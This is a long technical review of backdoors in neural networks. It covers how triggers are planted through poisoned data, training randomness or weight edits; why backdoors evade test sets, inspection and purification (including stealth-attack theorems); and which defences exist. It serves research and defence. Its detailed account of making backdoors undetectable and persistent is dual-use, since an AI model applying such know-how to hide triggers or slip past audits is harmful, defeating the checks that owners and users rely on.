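# Why Backdoors in Neural Networks Stay Hidden and Survive Defences

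## What a backdoor is, and what it means for one to be stealthy or persistent

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that makes the network give an output an attacker chose in advance whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. On every other input, the network behaves like an ordinary one trained for the same task. The attacks that started the field, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017, and the first defences followed a year later. The field has grown fast since then, and *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences alone.

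BadNets is still the simplest example. The attacker stamps a small square in a fixed place on a few training pictures and relabels them all as, say, "truck". A classifier trained on the altered collection sorts ordinary photographs correctly but calls anything with the square on it a truck. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran this attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, altering 150 of the 50,000 training pictures (0.3%). The backdoored network classified 94.7% of clean test images correctly, the same as a network trained on unaltered data, and the square triggered the attacker's chosen label every time.

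*Gaperon* (2025) introduced a family of open English and French language models in which the developers had deliberately planted a harmless backdoor. They added 25,600 poisoned samples to the training data so that a sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French. The largest model switches 99.3% of the time, although triggers made up only about 0.00005% of its training tokens. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) shuffled the three words and tested them on the 8-billion-parameter version. The original order worked in 98.9% of cases, four of the other five orders worked in about 96%, and full reversal still worked in 70%. The model had therefore learned a looser rule than the exact sequence its developers planted. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li,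 Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats triggers broadly, as a kind of condition that may be a word, a topic, a template or a change of language.

### Measuring a backdoor

We write f for the model, T(x) for the input x with the trigger added, y for the correct label and t for the attacker's target. Four quantities expressed in this notation describe most experiments.

- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right: Pr[f(x) = y].
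- Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output: Pr[f(T(x)) = t].
- Poison fraction is the number of altered training examples divided by the size of the training set.
- Trigger strength is the size of the change from x to T(x).

Definitions of attack success differ in which test inputs they count. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages over all of them, whereas *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) excludes those that already belong to the target class. With ten equally sized classes, a perfect classifier that had no backdoor and ignored the trigger would still score 10% under the first definition. A clean model may also react to the trigger pattern, so the experiments in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) measure both rates on the backdoored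 model and a matching clean one, using the same triggered images, and count the difference as the backdoor's effect.

A trigger's strength depends on the norm used to measure it, so a claim that a trigger is "small" should name the norm. Tajalli and colleagues compared the BadNets square with the Blended trigger, a faint pattern mixed into the whole picture. On CIFAR-10, the largest change to any pixel value averages 0.81 for the square and only 0.19 for Blended, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the total change over all pixels is 13 for the square and 230 for Blended.

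### How the rule gets in, and who can look

Attackers can install a backdoor in three ways. One is poisoned data, where the attacker alters some training examples and someone else trains on them without knowing. Dirty-label attacks such as BadNets also change the labels. Clean-label attacks alter only the inputs and leave the labels correct, so a person checking pictures against labels finds nothing wrong.

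An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the randomness used in training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan classifier. In one of the paper's constructions, the firm runs exactly the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm draws. The firm can then sell customers a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that gets the loan approved.

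The remaining way to plant a backdoor is to change the weights directly, for instance in a model file that others will download. DFBA, an attack of this kind that Tajalli and colleagues tested, poisons no data. It still reached 100% attack success on CIFAR-10, with 94.3% clean accuracy.

The channel matters because results about one often fail for another. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if a rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, then training is itself a way to learn the rule. A defender who holds as many labelled examples as the attacker used, both triggered and untriggered, can rerun the training and recover it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a backdoor planted through training randomness can escape every efficient inspection of the weights. The two results are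 compatible because they concern different channels and different tasks, since recovering a rule is not the same as noticing that one exists. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover all poisoned data, because it excludes training inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret rule. Abad and colleagues found that the vast majority of defence papers test only against dirty-label attacks, so someone worried about an edited model file can conclude little from those experiments.

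The defender's access matters just as much. A defender with white-box access sees all the weights, while one with black-box access sees only the outputs for inputs they choose. Definitions differ on whether white-box access includes the training data (Abad and colleagues include it), and a company that downloads a finished model normally has the weights but not the data. Kaneko cautions that the recovery result assumes the defender has examples of the trigger, which access to the weights does not provide.

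### Five meanings of stealth

Stealth is how hard it is to tell a backdoored model or its training data from clean ones. Papers use the word for at least five properties, and a backdoor can have one without the others.

The weakest measure of stealth is unchanged accuracy on a test set. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) measures stealth by clean accuracy, and Abbasi and colleagues treat a smaller drop in accuracy as greater stealth. But every competent attack passes this test. The bank in the loan example could check its classifier on held-out applications and find it excellent, because the firm's secret alteration hardly ever appears in an application by chance.

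A backdoor can also be stealthy because its trigger goes unnoticed in the input. WaNet, for example, warps an image slightly instead of stamping anything on it. How stealthy a trigger seems can depend on whether someone is screening the training set or live inputs. The Adap-Patch attack uses a fainter pattern in the poisoned training images than in the images that later set off the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured the later change as more than three times the size (6.77 against 2.06 in Euclidean distance).

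A backdoor may also leave no trace in internal features, meaning that the network's representations of triggered inputs do not stand apart from those of clean ones. But one test can miss a trace that another finds, as happened with the Latin trigger. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell from each layer whether the model was processing English or French. In much of the middle and later network, the probes labelled triggered text as English. But when the researchers corrupted the activations at the last position of the input, at any layer, the switch to French failed, so the signal was present there throughout the network. They suggest that it travels in directions unrelated to the ordinary difference between French and English. That geometric reading is less certain than the causal result, because the ordinary French direction is itself poorly defined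 in the layers where the probes missed the signal.

Leaving no trace in the weights is a separate property. Some backdoors depend on a few unusually sensitive channels that an inspector can identify, while others are spread across many channels. Tajalli and colleagues found that attacks with small traces in one place often had large ones elsewhere. The strongest version of the property is what Goldwasser and colleagues call white-box undetectability, which means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with access to the complete network. This guarantee is computational. A statistical guarantee would be stronger because it would hold against every test, however slow.

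Finally, Goldwasser and colleagues define a related property called non-replicability, which means that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone without the secret key to make a new one. Their own constructions show that it is independent of the other properties. Their randomness backdoor is undetectable in the weights, but its trigger is one fixed vector added to the input, so a single pair of clean and triggered inputs reveals the trigger. Another of their backdoors uses digital signatures. An observer can collect any number of its triggered inputs and still be unable to forge a new one, but they do not try to hide the signature-checking part from someone reading the weights. They left open whether one backdoor could be both undetectable in the weights and non-replicable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) later gave a construction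 that is both, for training procedures that end by obfuscating the network.

All five assume that the backdoor works. Tajalli and colleagues warn that a failed attack also leaves small traces, but such an attack should not be called stealthy. In their experiments, BppAttack succeeded on under 5% of triggered Tiny-ImageNet images at a poison fraction of 0.3%.

### Two kinds of persistence

Persistence is how much of a backdoor's effect remains after somebody changes the model. Much depends on what that person was trying to do.

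In ordinary fine-tuning, the owner doesn't suspect a backdoor and trains the model further for some other purpose. The backdoor survives if this training happens not to disrupt it. Goldwasser and colleagues give an extreme case. They show how to convert any network into one that computes the same function but whose gradient is zero for every loss function, so gradient descent never changes its weights. The new network has one more layer and is larger by only a constant factor. The theorem covers only gradient steps, not deleting neurons or editing weights by hand.

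Purification, by contrast, is any method that tries to remove the backdoor from a trained model while keeping its clean accuracy. The accuracy condition is needed because making the network useless would also remove the backdoor. The experiments in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* stop pruning once clean accuracy has fallen by more than 5%.

A purified model can also stop responding to the trigger but still relearn it more easily than a clean model would. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) took image classifiers from which three leading purification methods had apparently removed the backdoor, and fine-tuned them for a few epochs (passes over the data) on a set with a few poisoned samples. Attack success went back above 80% in most cases, while the same fine-tuning largely failed to backdoor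 clean models.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, report something similar for LoRA adapters, the small add-on weight matrices people use to customise language models. Removing one direction from each adapter matrix cut attack success from 60.4% to zero, but training on five poisoned examples brought it back to over 90% in a single epoch. A clean model trained on the same five examples was still at 0% after one epoch but reached 100% after two. Five examples are therefore enough to install the backdoor from nothing, and the purified model differs only in how quickly it picks the backdoor up again.

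### Defences and what they assume

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, describes an arms race in which each method relies on some observation about backdoors and is soon defeated by another. Filtering the training data requires access to it and relies on poisoned examples looking unusual, typically by forming a separate cluster in the network's features. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that would act as a trigger. Neural Cleanse, the best-known such method, looks for the smallest change that pushes inputs into each class and flags the network if one class needs a suspiciously small change. It therefore relies on the trigger being small and working on many inputs, and a trigger that varies between images or covers the whole image can defeat it.

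Pruning removes neurons, on the assumption that the backdoor depends on a few that the clean task can do without. Fine-tuning and unlearning adjust the weights. Plain fine-tuning relies on clean data to overwrite the backdoor, while unlearning trains the model to give correct answers on inputs that imitate triggered ones. According to Zhu and colleagues' analysis, unlearning can work fully only if the imitation closely resembles the real trigger and disturbs the clean task little. Input screening checks the inputs and leaves the model unchanged. STRIP blends each incoming image with others and flags it if the prediction barely changes, on the assumption that a trigger outweighs everything else in the image. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of defences act on the finished model, when the attack has already succeeded. They also found that over 73% were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10,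 two collections of tiny images, so good results there are weak evidence that a defence's assumption holds elsewhere.

Why, then, do backdoors escape notice and outlast removal? There are five main explanations:

- On the geometric account, a region of a high-dimensional space can hold almost none of the probability and still lie close to nearly every input (an effect of concentration of measure), so that test sets miss it and a small change reaches it.
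- The theory of adversarial examples starts from the fact that ordinary classifiers already err on slightly altered inputs, and treats a backdoor as a weakness of the same family that somebody arranged beforehand.
- If networks learn a trigger the way they learn fur or wheels, as one more useful feature, then it need not look foreign to an inspector or come away cleanly from the rest.
- Computational hardness would mean that the evidence is present in the weights but that finding it requires solving a problem for which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm exists.
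- The account from fine-tuning dynamics is that clean data hardly ever activates the parts of the network that respond to the trigger, so later training gives them little reason to change.

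## Why a test set misses a trigger in high dimensions

Owners usually check a model by running it on examples held out from training. According to the geometric account, even a secret, well-chosen test set can miss a backdoor, because a few thousand points leave almost every direction of a high-dimensional space unexamined. Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020) first turned this into a theorem in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. In what they call a stealth attack, someone with access to a finished network alters a small part of it so that one chosen input produces a chosen output while the test results stay the same. This is a backdoor installed by changing the weights directly, and its trigger is a single input.

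### Almost every direction is almost perpendicular

Fix one unit vector in n dimensions and draw another at random, with all directions equally likely. Their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In three dimensions every value from −1 to 1 is equally likely, and the chance of exceeding 0.3 is 35%. As n grows the values crowd around zero, with a typical size of 1/√n, and for any positive t

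Pr[inner product > t] ≤ exp(−nt²/2).

At n = 200, a typical inner product is about 0.07, and the chance of exceeding 0.3 is at most exp(−9), or about 1 in 8,000.

Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, call the same fact "waist concentration". Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. They also show that the number of directions that can all be nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the dimension of the space.

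The general phenomenon is concentration of measure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines it by taking a set that holds at least half of the probability, widening it by a distance ε, and finding the most probability that can still lie outside. On high-dimensional spheres, this amount falls exponentially fast as ε grows. If the original set is a hemisphere, the part left outside after widening is a cap around the opposite pole, and the inequality above limits the size of such a cap.

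### From one test point to the whole test set

A network turns each input into a latent vector of n numbers, and its later layers turn that vector into an output. Suppose the altered network contains one extra unit, which outputs zero unless the latent vector points far enough along a secret, randomly chosen direction. Let p be the largest chance that any given test point activates the unit. With M test points, the chance that at least one activates it is at most Mp (the union bound), so the chance that none does is at least 1 − Mp.

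This step doesn't require the test points to be independent or typical, because all the randomness is in the secret direction. The guarantee holds however cleverly the owner chooses the test points, as long as the owner doesn't know that direction.

Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, calculate p more carefully than the exponential bound does. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the latent vectors of all the test points lie in a ball of radius R. The trigger's latent vector lies in the ball too, at a distance δR from the centre. A margin γ, between 0 and 1, keeps the unit silent on any input that scores below γ times the trigger's own score. A test point can then set it off only if the cosine of its angle to the secret direction exceeds γδ. If the trigger's latent vector lies exactly where the random draw put it, the probability that the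 owner sees no change on any of the M points is at least

1 − M · [Γ(n/2) / (2√π · Γ(n/2 + 1/2))] · (1/γδ) · (1 − (γδ)²)^((n−1)/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. "No change" can be taken literally if the unit is a ReLU, which outputs exactly zero below its threshold.

The table shows this calculation for M = 2,500. Its last column gives 1/(2p), the smallest test set size for which the theorem does not rule out a 50% chance of detection.

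| n | γδ | Upper bound on p | Probability that 2,500 points all miss | Test points needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.019 | no guarantee | at least 27 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.0013 | no guarantee | at least 400 |
| 150 | 0.3 | 0.000097 | at least 0.76 | at least 5,200 |
| 200 | 0.3 | 0.0000079 | at least 0.98 | at least 63,000 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.0000017 | at least 0.996 | at least 300,000 |

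At n = 200, the term subtracted from 1 is 2,500 × 0.0000079, or about 0.02. At n = 50 it is about 47, so the theorem's lower bound on the probability is about −46, which gives no information. A test set may still miss the change in 50 dimensions, but this argument doesn't show that it will. With γδ at 0.3, the bound first rises above zero at n = 123.

Each extra dimension multiplies the required test set size by about 1/√(1 − (γδ)²), so the size grows exponentially. When γδ is 0.3, this factor is roughly 1.05, so the size doubles about every 15 dimensions and passes a billion at n = 400. The 2020 theorem draws the trigger from the whole ball and has the simpler bound 1 − M(1/2γ)^n, so the required test set size is of the order of 2^n when γ is close to 1.

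The last row of the table shows that the guarantee depends on more than dimension. Moving the trigger further out and narrowing the margin brings γδ closer to 1, which can bring the guarantee as close to certainty as one likes in any fixed dimension. However, the weights of an added sigmoid unit (a smooth alternative to ReLU) grow like 1/(1 − γ), which makes the unit easier to notice when someone inspects the weights.

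A test set can also miss a trigger for reasons unrelated to high dimensions. It misses the BadNets square because no test picture contains it. In this construction, it also always misses a trigger whose latent vector falls outside the ball, whatever n is. The theorem shows that a trigger can go unseen even when it lies no further from the centre than ordinary data do.

### Concentrational collapse

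The union bound counts every test point as a separate chance of catching the attacker. This overstates the attacker's risk when the test points are spread out in a high-dimensional ball, because nearly all of them are then in much the same position relative to the secret direction.

Theorem 3 of Tyukin and colleagues assumes that the test points are random and that their latent vectors fall in a ball of radius R/2 without clumping heavily. The chance that a vector lands in any smaller ball of radius r must be at most C(2r/R)^n, for some constant C. The failure probability then has two parts. The first is the chance that the secret direction happens to point towards the centre of the data, which doesn't depend on the test set's size M. The second still grows in proportion to M, but with an extra factor that shrinks exponentially as n grows. A test set that is large by the first theorem can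 therefore be small by this one, unless its size is exponential in n. Tyukin and colleagues call this effect "concentrational collapse".

The difference between Theorems 1 and 3 matters most when the trigger is imprecise. Let α be the distance between the trigger's latent vector and its intended position, as a fraction of δR. For n = 200, M = 2,500, C = 100 and γδ = 0.3, Theorem 1 gives a guarantee of only 0.105 at α = 0.05, while Theorem 3 gives 0.990. At α = 0.10, Theorem 1 gives no guarantee and Theorem 3 gives 0.886. Even if the secret direction is confined to 5 of the 200 dimensions, Theorem 3 still gives 0.565 at α = 0.10.

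### What happened on real networks

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Tyukin and colleagues kept 2,475 images as the secret test set. In all 20 attempts, adding a unit made the network give the trigger the chosen label without changing any test output. When the altered unit replaced an existing one, 17 of 20 attempts succeeded. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 secret images and an added unit, 13 of 20 succeeded. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the CIFAR-10 success rate is roughly 43% to 82%.

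Theorem 1 made no prediction for the MNIST runs, so these results don't confirm it. In the first run, n was 112 and α was 0.179, which puts the bound on p at 0.156 and makes the guarantee empty for more than six test images. Perfect accuracy wouldn't have fixed this, because 112 dimensions are too few when γδ is 0.3. The authors acknowledge that their bounds can be conservative, and the experiments show that test sets miss such changes more often than the theorem guarantees.

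Success also varies with the dimension and δ, which is a better check of the theorem. When the researchers cut the working dimension on MNIST to between 30 and 39, success with an added unit fell from 20 of 20 to 10 of 20. Doubling δ from 1/3 to 2/3 at about the same low dimension brought it back to 20 of 20. For n = 35 and a perfectly placed trigger, the simplified bound is uninformative at δ = 1/3 and about 0.86 at δ = 2/3.

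The triggers worked mostly because of the changes to the network, rather than a weakness it already had. The unmodified MNIST networks gave 14 of the 20 trigger images the same label as the images they came from. This distinguishes the attack from an ordinary adversarial example, although theorems about adversarial examples also use related geometry (the isoperimetric inequality). The theorem does not bound the size of the change to the input, because it does not measure distance between inputs. The triggers looked very similar to the original images on CIFAR-10 but noticeably different on MNIST.

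### Which dimension counts

The dimension n in these formulas is seldom the width of a layer. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) notes that data with many attributes needn't have many dimensions. In the CIFAR-10 network, the relevant layer has 128 units, but on average only about nine are non-zero for a given image. With the γδ of 0.45 used there, 1,000 test images and a perfectly placed trigger, n = 128 would guarantee a 0.99995 probability of success, while n = 9 would guarantee nothing. The observed success rate of 13 out of 20 is hard to reconcile with n = 128.

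The theorem assumes that some input has a latent vector close to the randomly drawn one, but a network can't produce every latent vector. For example, ReLU outputs are never negative. In the main MNIST runs, the triggers missed their intended positions by 18% to 44% of δR, even though the search used only units that were active for the starting image. The effective dimension for this argument is therefore the number of directions in which inputs can move the latent vector.

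Theorem 1 allows any arrangement of test points inside the ball, but Theorem 3 depends on how evenly the data fill the space. If the latent vectors lie in a subspace with fewer than n dimensions, the condition on small balls fails for every finite C, because the true probability shrinks too slowly as r falls. The sparse CIFAR-10 features have this problem, so Theorem 3 can't apply to all 128 coordinates as they stand. *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (2018) points out that the underlying separation theorems hold for a much wider class of distributions than the uniform or Gaussian. That helps when the data are moderately uneven, but data confined to fewer dimensions remain a problem.

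Data that vary along only a few directions can also help keep a unit silent. In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the same geometry for a legitimate purpose, marking a model so that its owner can later identify it. They place a detector along a random direction in d dimensions and bound its false alarms by roughly V/(d(Δ − m)²), where V is the total variance of the latent vectors, m is the length of their mean and Δ is the detector's threshold. If the data vary along only a few directions, V can stay small while d is large, and a random direction mostly misses the data. In their staining experiments, which included standard ImageNet classifiers, no ordinary image produced a stronger response than the trigger. An attacker therefore benefits most from a wide latent space in which ordinary data occupy few directions but specially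 made inputs can reach many more.

For language models, where the attacker can't adjust a prompt continuously, *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) replaces the width of the layer with a measured quantity called the intrinsic dimension. This is −1 − log₂P, where P is the probability that two sampled latent vectors x and y give a value of ⟨x − y, y⟩ at or above a chosen threshold. When the threshold is zero, points spread uniformly through a d-dimensional ball have an intrinsic dimension of exactly d. The chance that a random prompt activates an edit made for another prompt is at most 2^(−(1+k)/2), where k is the intrinsic dimension at a threshold set by the edit's sensitivity. By the union bound, if k = 33, the probability that none of 2,500 random prompts activates the edit is at least 0.98.

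In the three models the researchers examined, intrinsic dimension was typically much lower than the width of the latent space. It was low in the early layers, where edits were also less selective, and highest about halfway through. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt in the data activated an edit. These results support the geometric account better than the image experiments do, because the researchers measured the dimension instead of inferring it from the architecture.

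### Inspection and later training

A clean test result limits how often a detector already in place can raise false alarms. Sutton and colleagues prove a bound on that rate that doesn't require knowing the data distribution. If none of 2,500 random examples sets the detector off, the bound guarantees that fewer than about 3.9% of ordinary inputs would. But a competent backdoor also passes this test, so the owner learns very little about whether the model has a trigger.

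The argument also applies only to defenders who rely on tests. Someone who can read the weights may find the extra unit without ever hitting the secret direction. Tyukin and colleagues (2020) mention one possible sign, which is that with smooth activation functions, a one-unit change may need a large Lipschitz constant, meaning that the output can change very sharply with the input. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) found that attacks designed to be inconspicuous in inputs and features could still be identified in the parameters. However, its measure compares each unit's output with and without the trigger, so it shows that a trace exists, but not that a defender without the trigger would find it. Formal verification is not an easy substitute for testing either. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis,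 Gorban and colleagues, 2023) shows that for a large family of tasks, computing and verifying an ideally stable and accurate network is extremely challenging, if it is possible at all.

Persistence also needs a separate argument. Sutton and colleagues give a corollary showing that false alarms stay rare after fine-tuning, provided the further training shifts the detector's response by at most a small amount on every ordinary input. The corollary doesn't directly show that the trigger still works, because it bounds only the response to ordinary data. Their evidence for that comes from experiments, in which standard pruning had a relatively small effect on the detector's response and the mark also survived fine-tuning.

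Hiding from tests may conflict with resisting removal. A unit that stays silent on all ordinary data is easy to miss, but it can also be deleted with little effect on the model's normal performance. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes a backdoor that kept a high attack success rate under every defence tested. Its authors expected this because they had placed the backdoor along a direction that the model needs for its normal work. Their explanation depends on the direction's role in the model, whereas the test-set theorem requires only a direction that nobody else can guess.

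### What the authors recommend

Tyukin and colleagues propose several protections, most of which follow from the terms in their bounds. Owners can convert wide layers into deeper, narrower ones, or otherwise reduce the dimension of the latent space. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) likewise suggests estimating the intrinsic dimension at each layer and reducing it where necessary. The MNIST results suggest that reducing the dimension gives only partial protection, because a larger δ restored the attack's full success at low dimension. It may also make it harder for owners to correct a model's individual mistakes without disturbing its other behaviour, since Gorban and Tyukin use the same high-dimensional separation to do this.

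Pruning redundant units would leave an attacker fewer places to put a replacement. Of the 128 units in the attacked layer of the CIFAR-10 network, 85 could each be removed on its own without changing any result on the secret test set. Another proposal is to hide or randomise the gradients that guide the search for accurate triggers, making them harder to find, although the researchers accept that this may not always stop an attacker.

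Their remaining suggestion, which doesn't depend on geometry, is for the owner to compute a hash of the network, a short code that changes if the weights do, and check it while the model is running. This would expose a later change to a model downloaded from a trusted source, however few inputs the change affects. It would not help the bank whose outside firm planted the backdoor during training, because the bank never had a clean version to compare with.

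## What theorems about adversarial examples do and do not explain

The stealth-attack theorem explains how a test set can miss a trigger, but it doesn't show how far an ordinary input must move to reach one. Theorems about adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that even untampered models get wrong, address that distance. They prove that the geometry of some idealised data puts adversarial examples near almost every input of every classifier. For such data, it is less surprising that a small trigger can work. But real images don't satisfy the theorems' assumptions, and adversarial examples lack several properties that make a backdoor useful to an attacker.

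### How close the other classes are

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, prove their simplest result for inputs on the surface of a unit sphere in n dimensions. They measure distance along the surface, in radians. For a chosen class, R is the set of all points that the classifier assigns to that class. R must cover at most half of the sphere, and at most one class can fail this condition.

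1. Everything outside R covers at least half of the sphere.
2. Widen this outside set by a distance ε, so that it takes in every point of R within ε of it. By the isoperimetric inequality, the widened set is at least as large as a hemisphere widened by ε, because hemispheres grow the least.
3. A widened hemisphere misses at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
4. So at most this share of the sphere is safe, meaning that it lies in R and more than ε from any other label.
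5. Real inputs may cluster. If the class is nowhere more than V times as dense as a uniform spread, the chance of drawing a safe input is at most V times the safe share.

A random input from the class is therefore either misclassified already or within ε of an input with a different label, with probability at least

1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2).

The formula does not depend on the shape of the boundary. For a uniform class (V = 1) and a probability of 99%, it gives a distance of ε = √(8.28/(n−1)), which shrinks like 1/√n. This distance is 0.289 radians (17 degrees) at n = 100 and 0.052 radians (3 degrees) at n = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image.

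An attacker usually wants a particular label, and the region with that label may be much smaller than half of the sphere. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* handles this with a classical extension of the argument to sets of any size, which first widens the small region until it covers half of the sphere, then widens it again as before. The table shows the resulting distance on the sphere within which 99% of all points can reach the region.

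| Region's share of the sphere | n = 100 | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.29 | 0.052 | 0.0074 |
| 0.1% | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| One billionth | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.024 |

The last row gives figures for the geometric account of backdoors. A few thousand random test points would almost certainly miss a region that covers a billionth of the sphere. Yet in 3,072 dimensions, 99% of points on the sphere lie within 10 degrees of that region, wherever the attacker puts it.

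Images fill a cube rather than a sphere, since each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the cube, but the exponent in their printed formula is twice as large as the proof supports. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* corrects it. With the corrected formula and a class spread uniformly over the cube, the Euclidean distance needed for 99% is about 0.95 in every dimension. This distance shrinks only relative to the cube's diagonal, which is √n, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. The theorem guarantees much less if the limit is on the largest change to any single pixel instead of on Euclidean distance.

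### Why random noise rarely finds the weak points

Most changes of the same size as an adversarial one don't alter the classification. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) study this "paradox of apparent stability" in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems and trained a network on each. In the median problem, a gradient-based attack succeeded on 90% of test images. For each of these images, they then tried 2,000 random changes up to five times as long as the smallest successful attack. Only 2.6% of the images were misclassified after at least one of these changes. For a standard ResNet50 classifier on ImageNet, attacks succeeded on 94% of images, and random changes up to ten times as long succeeded on 2.5% of those.

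Their first theorem explains this for a flat boundary at distance ε from the input. A random change from a ball of radius δ crosses the boundary with probability at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary, so random noise moves an input only a small fraction of the noise's length towards the boundary. With 3,072 input dimensions and noise ten times as long as the shortest path, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most about 1 in 10 million.

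The theorem overstates how hard it is to find real networks' weak points with random noise. If it held exactly, 2,000 tries with noise ten times as long as the attack's perturbation would succeed on about 0.02% of images, but on CIFAR-10 they succeeded on 41%. This may be because the boundary curves around the image or because the attack missed a closer error.

The paradox also needs a gap between the classes. Sutton and colleagues construct a case in which two half-balls of data touch along their flat faces. Typical points then lie about 1/√n from the boundary, roughly as far as random noise moves them relative to it. With noise as large as the radius of the ball, at least 12% of random changes flip the label, even as n grows without limit. With a fixed gap, this probability falls to zero as n grows, so the gap that protects ordinary inputs from noise also hides their vulnerability to chosen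 changes.

Random testing can still reveal the weakness if the noise is large enough, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) show in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image, and the model errs on a fraction μ of the noisy copies. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error is at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the original image, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the original, 24 times as far as the nearest error.

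A tester can therefore find such a weakness with a few hundred noisy copies if the length of the noise grows with √n. In Sutton and colleagues' theorem, the number of copies needed grows exponentially with n when the length of the noise stays at a fixed multiple of ε. Ford and colleagues found that the flat-boundary formula was close to correct for most test images in several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. In one ImageNet example, it predicted an error at distance 0.246 and the attack found one at 0.189.

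The formula is of limited use against backdoors. It works because the errors near an ordinary image fill something like a half-space, so noise reaches them fairly often. An attacker can give a trigger region a different shape. For example, Gaussian noise will almost never produce a BadNets square in the right place, so a model that passes a noise test may still have that backdoor.

### When one change works on many inputs

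The BadNets square is a single change that works on nearly every picture. The sphere theorem doesn't guarantee that such a change exists, because each input may need a different one.

The same is true of the "universal adversarial examples" in Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of lecture notes from MIT. Despite the name, the notes define these by the property that every input has some error nearby. Their argument uses strings of n random bits. If the model errs on a fraction μ of all strings, Talagrand's inequality shows that the share of strings within b bit-flips of an error is at least

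1 − exp(−b²/n)/μ.

With μ = 1% and n = 3,072, flipping at most 169 bits (5.5%) is enough to reach an error from 99% of strings. With a million bits, flipping 0.3% is enough. The notes give two caveats. The argument covers almost all inputs rather than every one, and it assumes the bits are independent, which pixels and words are not.

A change that works on many images needs further explanation. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reported that a single small change, added to any image, can make a network misclassify most natural images. The paper argued that if the boundary had unrelated orientations near different images, the best shared change would have to be about as large as random noise would need to be. Because the changes it found were smaller, it suggested that the shortest paths from images to the boundary lie mostly in a low-dimensional subspace.

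*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) turned this suggestion into a theorem. The theorem applies when the boundary is locally flat and the shortest paths to it from the inputs lie in m dimensions. If distances are scaled so that every input is 1 away from the boundary, there is a single vector of length at most √(em)/δ such that, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs, either adding or subtracting it changes the label. Random noise would need a length of order √d, where d is the dimension of the input.

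For a linear classifier with ten classes, m is 9, and the bound for fooling 90% of inputs is about 49. On CIFAR-10, √d is 55, so the theorem guarantees almost no advantage over noise. On a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is 388, and the guaranteed advantage is substantial.

The bound is too loose to explain deep networks, whose shortest paths span more dimensions than there are classes. A second theorem therefore assumes that the boundary curves around the inputs along m shared directions, staying inside a disc of radius 1/κ. The bound on the shared change becomes

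√(2 ln(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ.

With m = 100, κ = 1/4 and δ = 0.1, this is about 3, compared with 165 from the flat theorem. The guarantee does not cover a further share of inputs, whose size depends on how often the curvature condition fails. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such shared directions in then state-of-the-art image classifiers, and random vectors drawn from them worked well as universal changes.

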